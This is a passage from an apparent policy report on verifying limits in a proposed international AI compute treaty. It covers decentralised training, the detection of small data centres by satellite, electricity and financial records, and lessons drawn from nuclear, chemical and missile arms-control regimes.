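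That forecast concerns people who train models openly and have to attract participants. A state that wanted to evade a treaty might already own the chips. MIRI's 2026 simulation projects that hardware below the proposed reporting lines could exceed existing training thresholds, at steeply rising cost, though it extrapolates far beyond tested scales. Rahman recommends countermeasures that don't depend on spotting a large building, including chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and limits on both memory and speed.

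*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would therefore require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper itself warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Kryś and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but not how many a developer needs. The companies with the most chips can adopt the same methods, and export controls on chips remain useful. Their reply supports controlling the supply of chips more than exempting small sites.

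### Later training and everyday use

The runs described so far are pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems, which can take much less computation. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model by training it on 14.8 billion more tokens. This took about 6 × 10^21 operations, a little over 1 per cent of the number used in pre-training. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 16 H100s at a single site could do it in five days.

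Reinforcement learning can take much more computation but is easier to divide. Most of the work is producing attempts at a problem, which separate machines can do independently. They need regular copies of the updated model, but they can use a version several steps old and send back only short texts. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB. A machine can download this in about 85 minutes at 100 megabits per second while it keeps using the previous version.

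Prime Intellect used this approach in its INTELLECT-2 run, which further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on attempts from more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI. The machines that produced the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the original model, though they can't say whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

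Everyday use needs no communication between sites if each can hold the whole model. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a finished model with 671 billion parameters stored at one byte each. If the model is too large for one site, the sites that share it must pass each token through every part of the model before they can begin the next token. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* measures one trip across the network per token for an ordinary model split this way. If a trip took 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take at least 50 seconds. The paper's own design needs only one trip for a whole passage, but the paper tests it only on a simple text-prediction task.

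Serving millions of users takes far more compute than running a single copy of a model. Kryś and colleagues point out that widespread use of even a freely available model requires specialised compute, most of which is in large clusters and costs more than most people can afford.

### Consequences for a lighter rule

The published runs are far below 10^26 FLOP, so if a ban were set there, small independent sites could have light duties for now. The draft treaty's ban at 10^24 would prohibit a run only about twice as large as Covenant-72B. Even the margin below 10^26 might not last. If decentralised runs kept growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass the EU threshold in about a year and California's in less than two. That growth may not continue, however. Pluralis-8B came four months after Covenant-72B and was 18 times smaller, although it used much weaker hardware.

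Covenant-72B also shows how much the choice of trigger affects which sites must be declared. Each participant's eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, so every site would have been subject to declaration under the draft treaty's trigger of 16. Under a trigger of 1,000, even the whole network combined would have been exempt. A lighter rule that still required small server rooms to register would therefore have given inspectors a list of the sites in the largest of these runs. Most of the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B would have escaped registration, but together they did only the work of 19 H100s, so exempting consumer cards currently weakens a training limit very little.

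The results from Google matter more for an owner with several medium-sized data centres. Eight such sites can train a model almost as well as one, and nearly as fast, so the owner could easily satisfy a rule applied to each site separately without reducing what they could do. This supports adding together all the chips that one owner controls, as Baker and colleagues propose. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a thousand independent rooms could do the same.

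Splitting a run among many sites also gives inspectors more opportunities to find it. Under the sample rulebook's formula, an inspector would visit a site with 18 H100-equivalents about every 320 days, so an 80-day run would have a 25 per cent chance of coinciding with a visit to any particular site. If 20 sites took part throughout and inspectors chose their dates independently, the chance of at least one visit during the run would be over 99 per cent. The inspector would still have to recognise the work as part of a joint run. If inspectors recognised it on only one visit in ten, the chance of discovery would fall to about 40 per cent. Light inspection of small sites therefore depends heavily on the protected logs in the sample rulebook.

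Finding one site would not stop a dispersed training run, since Covenant-72B kept training as participants joined and left. The coordinator is a better target, as long as the run has one. Covenant-72B, for example, depended on a validator and on commercial online storage. A rule for joint runs could place duties on the providers of such services, but it would have to apply throughout the run because the participants may change.

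A limit in FLOP counts all operations, whether or not they improve the model. If training across 10,000 sites really takes six times as much compute, a dispersed run that stopped just below 10^24 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one trained on a single cluster with about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The same limit would therefore restrict capability more on dispersed hardware. This gives some reason to accept a less certain check at small sites, but only for pre-training, where the loss of efficiency applies.

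A lighter rule offers less protection against later training, because one small site can adapt an existing model, and many small sites can work together over slow connections to train a model through practice on tasks. Limiting the size of each site would not prevent this. An agreement would have to control who obtains a capable model, or require owners to declare later training even when it uses few chips. Everyday use is even harder to limit by size, because a site too slow to train a frontier model may still be able to run one.

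## How small a site can be before outside detection fails

Inspectors can visit a room with 18 H100-equivalents only if they know it exists. If the owner doesn't declare it, someone has to find it from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how much harder this becomes as sites shrink, comparing sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They look for each method's "enforcement breaking point", the size below which it stops working. For outside detection as a whole, they put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW). The draft treaty's declaration trigger is 16 H100-equivalents, so a site could be 600 times larger than the trigger and still go unnoticed.

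### Cooling equipment in satellite images

A satellite can photograph the equipment that removes heat from a building, though not the chips inside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual.

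Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment, and there are more of them, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
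| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from Pilz and Heim, who are 70 per cent confident in the range for 10 MW but think it is probably too low, because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. They did not estimate the count for 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten could only place it between the other two.

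The main test of the 10 MW limit used a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This supports the idea of a limit but doesn't locate it precisely, because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW and the program might recognise some of that size. Four misses are also too few to show that detection fails completely at small sites, since a program that recognised half of them would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time.

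A search also needs a low false-alarm rate, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not report one. A program that examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms, about the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

Human analysts can use other clues. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They still find some large sites hard to assess. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as equipment packs more power into the same space.

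Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, from more angles, and might resolve some doubtful cases at 1,000 H100-equivalents. But their pictures show only the outside of a building, and a state can refuse them access to its airspace.

### Electricity records

A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company's records could therefore reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above. Wasil and colleagues suggest that analysts could also roughly estimate a site's computation from its energy use, but they expect these estimates to reveal only large violations.

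Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, a load that is hard to overlook. A steady load of 10 MW is still visible to the electricity company, but the company can't tell from the load alone that the customer is a data centre. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about 75 MW. A site drawing 0.1 MW resembles any of the millions of American businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment that never switch off.

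Koopmanschap and Barten rate electricity records as only partly useful for detecting sites of 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, and useless for sites of 100. The records also belong to the electricity company, so a foreign inspector would need its cooperation or a spy.

Other physical signs are even weaker. The heavy network traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, so monitoring the internet won't reveal it. Sensors can detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment only near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

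### Recognising a site and finding one

Clymer's program had to recognise a data centre in a picture, but an inspecting body would first have to decide which pictures to examine. Epoch AI often starts with news reports or company announcements. For example, a newspaper report led its researchers to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. They then searched images of the county for cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Inspectors looking for an undeclared site would have no announcement from its owner to start from.

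Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The percentage seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which calculated it from a smaller total of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, attributing about 2.5 million of them to 13 large American sites.

Coverage has since tripled. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024.

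These figures are weak evidence about sites near the 10 MW limit. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment, an average of about 159 MW each. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. In practice, the best public search becomes unreliable at about ten times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten give. A better-funded search could probably narrow that gap, since Epoch relies largely on public documents and commercial images.

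The search also works better in some countries than in others. American authorities often publish building and air-quality permits, which can reveal the number and power of a site's backup generators. Other countries may publish much less. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a display of Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on a method that finds so few sites in one of the two countries.

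### Why an owner is not an address

The ownership figures look more encouraging, since Epoch AI attributed 78 per cent of the chips to particular companies, but it did so without tracking individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its researchers estimate total sales and divide them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. They don't try to determine where the chips are.

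A company may own data centres in several countries, so knowing that it bought a million chips doesn't reveal which buildings contain them. The immediate buyer may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may take weeks or months to reach a working site. The estimates for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips, so those chips may be listed under someone who no longer has them.

The owner may not be the user either. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. In September 2026 it launched a separate database, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), to estimate how much compute the largest developers use. An inspector investigating a banned training run might need to know who owns the chips, who is using them and where they are.

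Inspectors could still start from who owns the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An inspecting body could ask each of these companies for a list of its sites and compare the list with the company's purchases.

Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip ownership to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. They think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not, leaving about a million unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could then be much larger than a million chips. This assumes that companies with traceable purchases hide nothing, which may not hold if a government wants them to help it cheat. The limit is also too high to be very useful, because a million H100-equivalents in one place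 would rival the largest known data centres. The same chips could be split among 1,000 sites of 1,000 each, all below the size that satellites reliably detect.

### How firm the 10 MW limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis of public material. It shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research doesn't reflect. It is unclear how far those abilities extend to AI hardware. The Institute for Progress, a research organisation, recommends that US agencies "develop and operationalize" ways of monitoring AI compute unilaterally, which suggests that the agencies' current methods are incomplete.

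A site can be larger and still escape outside detection if its owner tries to hide it. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000. They think hiding the larger site would be difficult but can't rule it out, and they describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. These ratings matter more for verification than those for ordinary data centres, because a treaty violator has a strong reason to hide.

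Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellite images had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a site and electricity records a 40 per cent chance, and the two were independent, together they would have a 70 per cent chance. But an owner who wanted to hide the site would try to defeat both, so they would probably fail together more often, and the combined chance would be lower than 70 per cent.

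Baker and colleagues put less weight on satellite images, treating them as a supplement to stronger methods. This fits their aim of verifying compliance even when a state is determined to hide violations.

The limit also depends on the chips, because an observer can detect only power and heat. By Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, holds about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, while the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle holds about 790. A site with 10 MW of computing equipment could therefore hold about 12,400 or 7,900 H100-equivalents, depending on its hardware. As chips perform more operations per watt, the largest site that can escape notice will hold more computing capacity, while a treaty's trigger in H100-equivalents stays the same.

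How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. At the speeds the draft treaty assumes, 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^25 operations in 12 days but would need 3.2 years to reach 10^27, the highest ceiling among the proposals. If the ceiling were 10^27, satellites could find most single sites able to break it soon enough to matter, provided that nobody was hiding them. Satellites would be less useful if sites worked together, as eight data centres in Google's experiments could. Eight sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would reach 10^27 in about five months.

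### Finding sites below the limit

Below about 10 MW, inspectors have to look for evidence of chips and people instead of distinctive buildings. They can compare a chip registry with what they find, question employees, follow payments or make challenge inspections.

Financial records can help detect sites too small to identify in satellite images, because AI chips are an unusual purchase even when the building is ordinary. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment costs $38 billion per gigawatt. If small sites cost as much per megawatt as large ones, the equipment would cost about $380 million for a 10 MW site and $3.8 million for a 0.1 MW site. Many businesses spend $3.8 million without attracting attention, but few spend that much on AI chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering,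 and that governments could compare those reports with customs data. They cite one bank's report from the early 2010s, which exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

Another advantage of customs data is that small shipments add up. A hundred sites with 100 chips each might all be invisible from above, but the country would still have imported 10,000 more chips than its declared sites could account for. Comparing imports with declared sites can show that chips are missing, but not where they are, and it requires accurate totals. A 1 per cent error in a count of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 sites at the 10 MW limit or more than 12,000 sites at the draft treaty's trigger.

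Informants can supply a site's address. Wasil and colleagues suggest that they could include contractors and local residents, and cite a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. After three informants revealed in 2016 that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the bank paid $415 million and the informants received $83 million. A state could prevent its citizens from contacting a foreign inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues therefore also propose regular in-person interviews, so that employees would not have to make the first approach.

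Baker and colleagues consider informant programmes and interviews ready to use because they need no new technology. They are less sure how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. National intelligence could also help, but other countries would find its evidence harder to check.

A large network of small sites is more exposed to informants than a single site with a handful of insiders. MIRI expects that secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware would take tens of thousands of sites. If one technician could look after 50 sites, a network of 10,000 would need 200 technicians. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the network, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 per cent. This assumes that the technicians know or suspect what the sites are for. Informants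 are therefore a better safeguard against training runs spread across many sites than against someone modifying a dangerous model in a single room.

Challenge inspections can confirm a report, but they are a poor way to search for sites. MIRI's draft would also allow the United States and China to inspect sites at random. At 300 visits a year, inspectors could see every data centre above 10 MW in about one to four and a half years, on Pilz and Heim's estimates, but those above 0.1 MW would take between 33 and 100 years. A site disguised as something else wouldn't be on the inspectors' list of data centres.

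A single legal duty can therefore cover every site above 16 H100-equivalents, but inspectors could not enforce it the same way at large and small sites. They could check a declaration of 50,000 H100-equivalents against satellite images, but they would have almost no way to know about an undeclared site with 50 unless an informant or a payment record led them to it. The low threshold would still help if inspectors happened upon an undeclared room with 50 chips, because the failure to declare would itself be a violation and they would not need to prove what the chips had computed.

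### Tracking new chips to shrink the search

Defenders of a low trigger can reply that a working chip registry limits the search to chips made before the agreement began. A violator could try to make new chips in a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the sites that would use its chips.

The initial search would still be large. If Epoch's December estimate is right, more than half of the world's AI compute is at sites outside its database. States would have owners' declarations, which Epoch lacks, but under the draft they would have only 120 days to locate every covered cluster. Each year of delay before an agreement adds to the number of chips that inspectors must account for.

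Some of the hidden chips would break down over time, and their owners could not easily replace them, but better algorithms could make the remaining chips more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as in the estimate that the draft treaty cites, 1,000 hidden H100s could do after two years what had required 9,000 at the start. Tracking limits how many chips a violator can have, but it doesn't stop the number needed for a dangerous capability from falling towards the number the violator already has.

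Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first, but they advise against concentrating research on it because progress may be harder there than in tracking chips or monitoring known sites. Their advice supports starting the registry early, since nobody will later have to find chips in ordinary buildings if those chips were registered at the factory.

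## How nuclear, chemical and missile treaties divided their rules

Proposals for AI agreements borrow many of their methods from arms control. Wasil and colleagues give a precedent for each of their checking methods, and MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has an appendix that connects it to existing agreements. Arms control negotiators also had to deal with large and small sites, and with weapons that moved. They generally applied the same prohibition to every state in the same legal position but varied the inspections, and some of the distinctions they made caused problems later.

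### A common measure for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It measures the material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency's 2022 glossary, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, sets the figure for plutonium at 8 kg. An older IAEA table gives the same figure for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

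The measure is the same in every country, but inspectors check some materials more thoroughly than others. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. If 1 per cent of the items in a large store were false, inspectors would need to sample about 230 to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false item, but only 23 for a 20 per cent chance.

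Inspection frequency also varies with the material. The agency's traditional goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. The sample rulebook for AI hardware sets the interval between visits to small server rooms on the same principle.

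The most unequal part of the nuclear regime is its prohibition on weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. States without weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five have voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA inspects only facilities it selects from a list the state offers. Differences in how often inspectors visit are minor compared with the unequal prohibition.

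### The exemption for small quantities

Many states have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material, perhaps some uranium shielding in a hospital. Since 1974, such a state has been able to add a small quantities protocol to its safeguards agreement, which suspends most of the detailed procedures. The IAEA says the protocol is meant to reduce the burden on these states while keeping the safeguards system intact.

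To qualify, a state must stay below limits in its main agreement. The standard text allows 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of thorium. It doesn't count every kilogram of enriched uranium equally. For uranium below 20 per cent enrichment, the formula is:

counted weight = actual weight × 5 × (enrichment)²

The formula counts 125 kg of uranium at 4 per cent enrichment as 1 kg. Like H100-equivalents, it converts different things into one unit according to how useful they are for the forbidden purpose. The limits are uneven, however, because 1 kg of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, while 10 tonnes of natural uranium is a whole one.

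The original protocol had a worse flaw. It suspended the state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report of all nuclear material, along with the IAEA's right to inspect. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the IAEA could not verify that a state qualified for the exemption, and in effect granted it unless information cast doubt on the state's eligibility. The state also did not have to describe a new facility when it decided to build one. It only had to give six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association.

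In 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its governing board that the agency could either stop granting protocols and ask states to give up existing ones, or tighten the protocol's text. He preferred the first option in his report, according to *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005), because states would then submit regular accounts and receive routine inspections. The board chose the second. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) records that the board considered the old protocol a weakness in the system and made three changes. A state with an existing or planned facility can no longer have a protocol, every state must make an initial report and provide early design information, and the agency may inspect.

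The IAEA (2005) counted 76 states with protocols in force. The board could not impose the new text on them, because each state had to agree to it in an exchange of letters. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by the end of June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original. Saudi Arabia, which was building a research reactor, gave up its original protocol only in the twelve months before that.

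The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether states with the original protocol are keeping their obligations. In 2024 it reached conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. Twenty years after the reform, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) still urged the remaining states to change their protocols.

The protocol keeps the prohibition unchanged but reduces the other three parts of the rule for small holders. Its history supports light duties for a small server room, but not an exemption so complete that inspectors can't check who qualifies. An owner could register once, accept the possibility of a visit and otherwise have no duties. The slow conversion also suggests that an AI agreement should include a way to tighten its exemptions without the separate consent of every state that benefits from them.

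### Plans for each state, and the charge of bias

Until the 1990s, the IAEA's checks depended mainly on the type of facility and the material in it. Inspectors treated a reactor of a given type the same way in any state with the same type of agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, much of it outside the places the agency had been inspecting. The agency began to look at each state as a whole, and in 2001 it introduced the first plan for an individual state. By 2014 it had 53 such plans.

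To make a plan under the current procedure, agency staff go through four steps:

1. They list the technically plausible ways in which the state could obtain material for a weapon. One path might be to divert spent fuel from a reactor, separate the plutonium in a hidden laboratory and convert it to metal.
2. They estimate how long each path would take and classify it as two years or less, two to five years, or five years or more.
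3. They set a target for detecting each step. Short paths and those that involve sensitive material get higher targets.
4. They choose inspections and other checks that meet the targets, within what the state's agreement allows.

Two states with identical reactors can therefore receive different numbers of visits. If one of them also has the industry and knowledge to separate plutonium, its path to a weapon is shorter.

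Several governments questioned the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that Russia in particular asked whether information from third parties would make the system biased and subjective. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) praised the old system as universal because it set the same requirements for facilities of a certain type, whatever a state's affiliation or political system. He argued that once the agency decided how closely to inspect each state, it could be pressured to punish some countries and reward others for loyalty, and that a hostile intelligence service might supply false information to make a state look suspicious.

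Berdennikov objected more precisely to some of the six factors that the agency considers when it makes a plan. These are the type of agreement and the agency's conclusions so far; the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities; its own accounting system; the agency's ability to use certain methods there; the state's cooperation; and the agency's past experience in the state. He called the last two subjective because they rest on the judgement of the agency's staff. He also thought the phrase "related technical capabilities" was vague enough to cover almost anything.

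The IAEA had already defended its method in the August 2014 report that Berdennikov was criticising. It said that its list of factors was objective and complete and included no political considerations. It promised to follow the same procedure for all states with the same type of agreement and not to move effort from one group of states to another. It also said that individual plans created no new rights or duties. In its 2025 report, the IAEA said that its method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

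The IAEA has the stronger argument on technical capability. A state that could produce weapons material in one year needs closer attention than one that would need ten, and treating them alike would waste visits on the second. The agency has also reduced the room for judgement by adopting standard times for building and running a model secret plant. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped with this work. The IAEA reports that the revised method left the expected number of visits unchanged or lower for almost every state, though this is its assessment of its own reform.

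The answer on cooperation is weaker because, although the agency can count refused visits and late reports, somebody still has to decide how much they matter. Russia has not accepted the answer. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* called the individual plans "merely an experiment" until the board had considered and decided on a full report.

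An AI agreement could avoid part of this dispute if its inspections varied only according to things both sides can count, such as chips, memory and bandwidth. MIRI's draft also varies its checks according to a site's sensitivity, so it would invite the same complaint.

### Four classes of chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, separates the prohibition from the inspections more clearly than any other treaty discussed here. No member may develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine only what a state must declare and what inspectors check.

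Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 consists mainly of chemicals from which someone could make them. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry produces in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. A fourth class covers other plants that make organic chemicals. The thresholds in the Convention's Verification Annex apply to a year's activity:

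| Class | Declaration required | Routine inspection | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except less than 100 g in a laboratory for research or medical purposes | Every declared facility | Set for each facility according to risk |
| Schedule 2 | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | According to risk, at most twice a year |
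| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | Random selection, at most twice a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | Random selection, at most twice a year |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. A plant between the two must report its activity but gets no routine inspections. The AI proposals tend to discuss a single threshold, but an agreement could likewise require clusters of more than 16 chips to be registered and limit routine inspections to much larger ones. The inspecting body would then know about small sites without visiting them all.

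Visits also differ in length and notice. An inspection of a Schedule 2 plant may last up to 96 hours and requires 48 hours' notice, while an inspection of a Schedule 3 plant may last up to 24 hours and requires 120 hours' notice. Suspected violations fall under a single procedure, the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any place in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. No member had used this right by 2025, so nobody knows how well it would work.

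The division of routine inspections among types of site has caused disagreement for years. In 2019 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, carried out 241 industry inspections, of which 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 plants, 19 at Schedule 3 plants and 169 at other chemical plants. About 5,000 industrial sites were liable to inspection, so at that rate an average site would be inspected about once every 20 years.

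Some governments and analysts wanted more visits to the fourth class because many of its plants can switch quickly between products. Such a plant might be easier to convert to nerve agents than a large works that produces only phosgene. Others replied that the Convention ranks chemicals by risk and that inspectors should concentrate on the scheduled chemicals. The dispute is about whether to classify a site by what it makes or by what it could make. Rules that treat a warehouse of gaming cards more lightly than a data centre of the same speed would raise the same question.

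A limit on visits adds another imbalance. For Schedule 3 and other plants together, a state can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 20 sites could therefore have a fifth of them inspected in one year, while a country with 1,000 could have only a fiftieth inspected. The cap protects large industries from constant visits, but it also means that a smaller share of sites is inspected in the countries that have the most.

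Lists also go out of date. In 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The Convention already banned such a weapon, but its schedules did not include Novichok agents until June 2020. A broad prohibition can cover inventions that the inspection rules have missed, which is a reason not to write a list of current chips or devices into the prohibition.

The Convention's one clear success is the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, which the OPCW confirmed in July 2023. But this success provides little evidence on whether sorting chemical plants into classes works, because inspectors watched those weapons being destroyed at dedicated facilities. It also excludes weapons that members failed to declare. OPCW investigators found that Syria's forces had used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

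### Missiles that could leave their bases

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, counted mobile and fixed missiles towards the same overall limits but added special rules for mobile ones because they were harder to monitor. A satellite can count fixed silos, but a missile on a lorry can disappear into a forest, and its crew may be able to reload the launcher with another.

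Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of at most 5 square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. Every restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. Launchers could leave the restricted area for routine movements, but could leave the deployment area only for relocations or dispersals. Each side had to notify the other of relocations. Each side knew where the other's missiles were based, but not always where they were at a given moment. The owner of a containerised data centre might accept a similar arrangement.

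Each side could also ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open, with shelter roofs pulled back, so that satellites could count them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly aid satellite monitoring by banning interference with satellites and requiring states to exchange data.

Because mobile launchers could be reloaded, each side was also limited to 250 spare missiles for them, and every missile built for a mobile launcher carried a unique identifier. To prevent anyone from building extra missiles in secret, American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk in Russia, as they had since 1988 under an earlier treaty, and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The Soviet side had the right to monitor a plant in Utah.

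These rights were equal on paper, but the United States had no mobile intercontinental missiles in service. Most of the special rules therefore restricted only Moscow's forces, and Russia came to regard the monitoring at Votkinsk as one-sided. Special rules for containers might cause the same resentment if one army relied on containers and its rival did not, because the rules would in effect bind only one country.

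New START, in force from February 2011, dropped the permanent monitoring at the factory, the size limits on restricted areas and the separate ceilings for mobile missiles. It kept the requirement to base mobile launchers at declared bases. It also extended identifiers, which START I had required only for mobile missiles, to every intercontinental and submarine-launched missile and every heavy bomber. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, when its inspectors could compare identifiers with the declared list.

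The second treaty therefore used more uniform methods than the first. This required trust, which 15 years of data from START I had already built. Critics in the US Senate worried that Russia could hide new mobile missiles more easily, but the US State Department judged Russia to be complying with the treaty until Russia refused inspections. By early 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

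Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia withdrew its sites from inspection in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, it had gone without inspections for almost six of its 15 years. The failure was political and doesn't show that identifiers worked badly. But without resident inspectors, a regime loses its on-site checks when one side stops admitting visitors. Resident inspectors can be expelled too, although their departure would at least be a warning.

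### Reactors that move

Mobility is now a problem for nuclear safeguards too. Under the standard agreement, the design information that states provide for each facility includes its geographic location. Russia already operates a floating nuclear power plant in the Arctic port of Pevek, and several companies are designing reactors small enough to transport. The IAEA says it is preparing for new reactor types, including floating and micro modular reactors. Its staff try to identify suitable equipment and checks while engineers are still designing a plant, when changes are easier.

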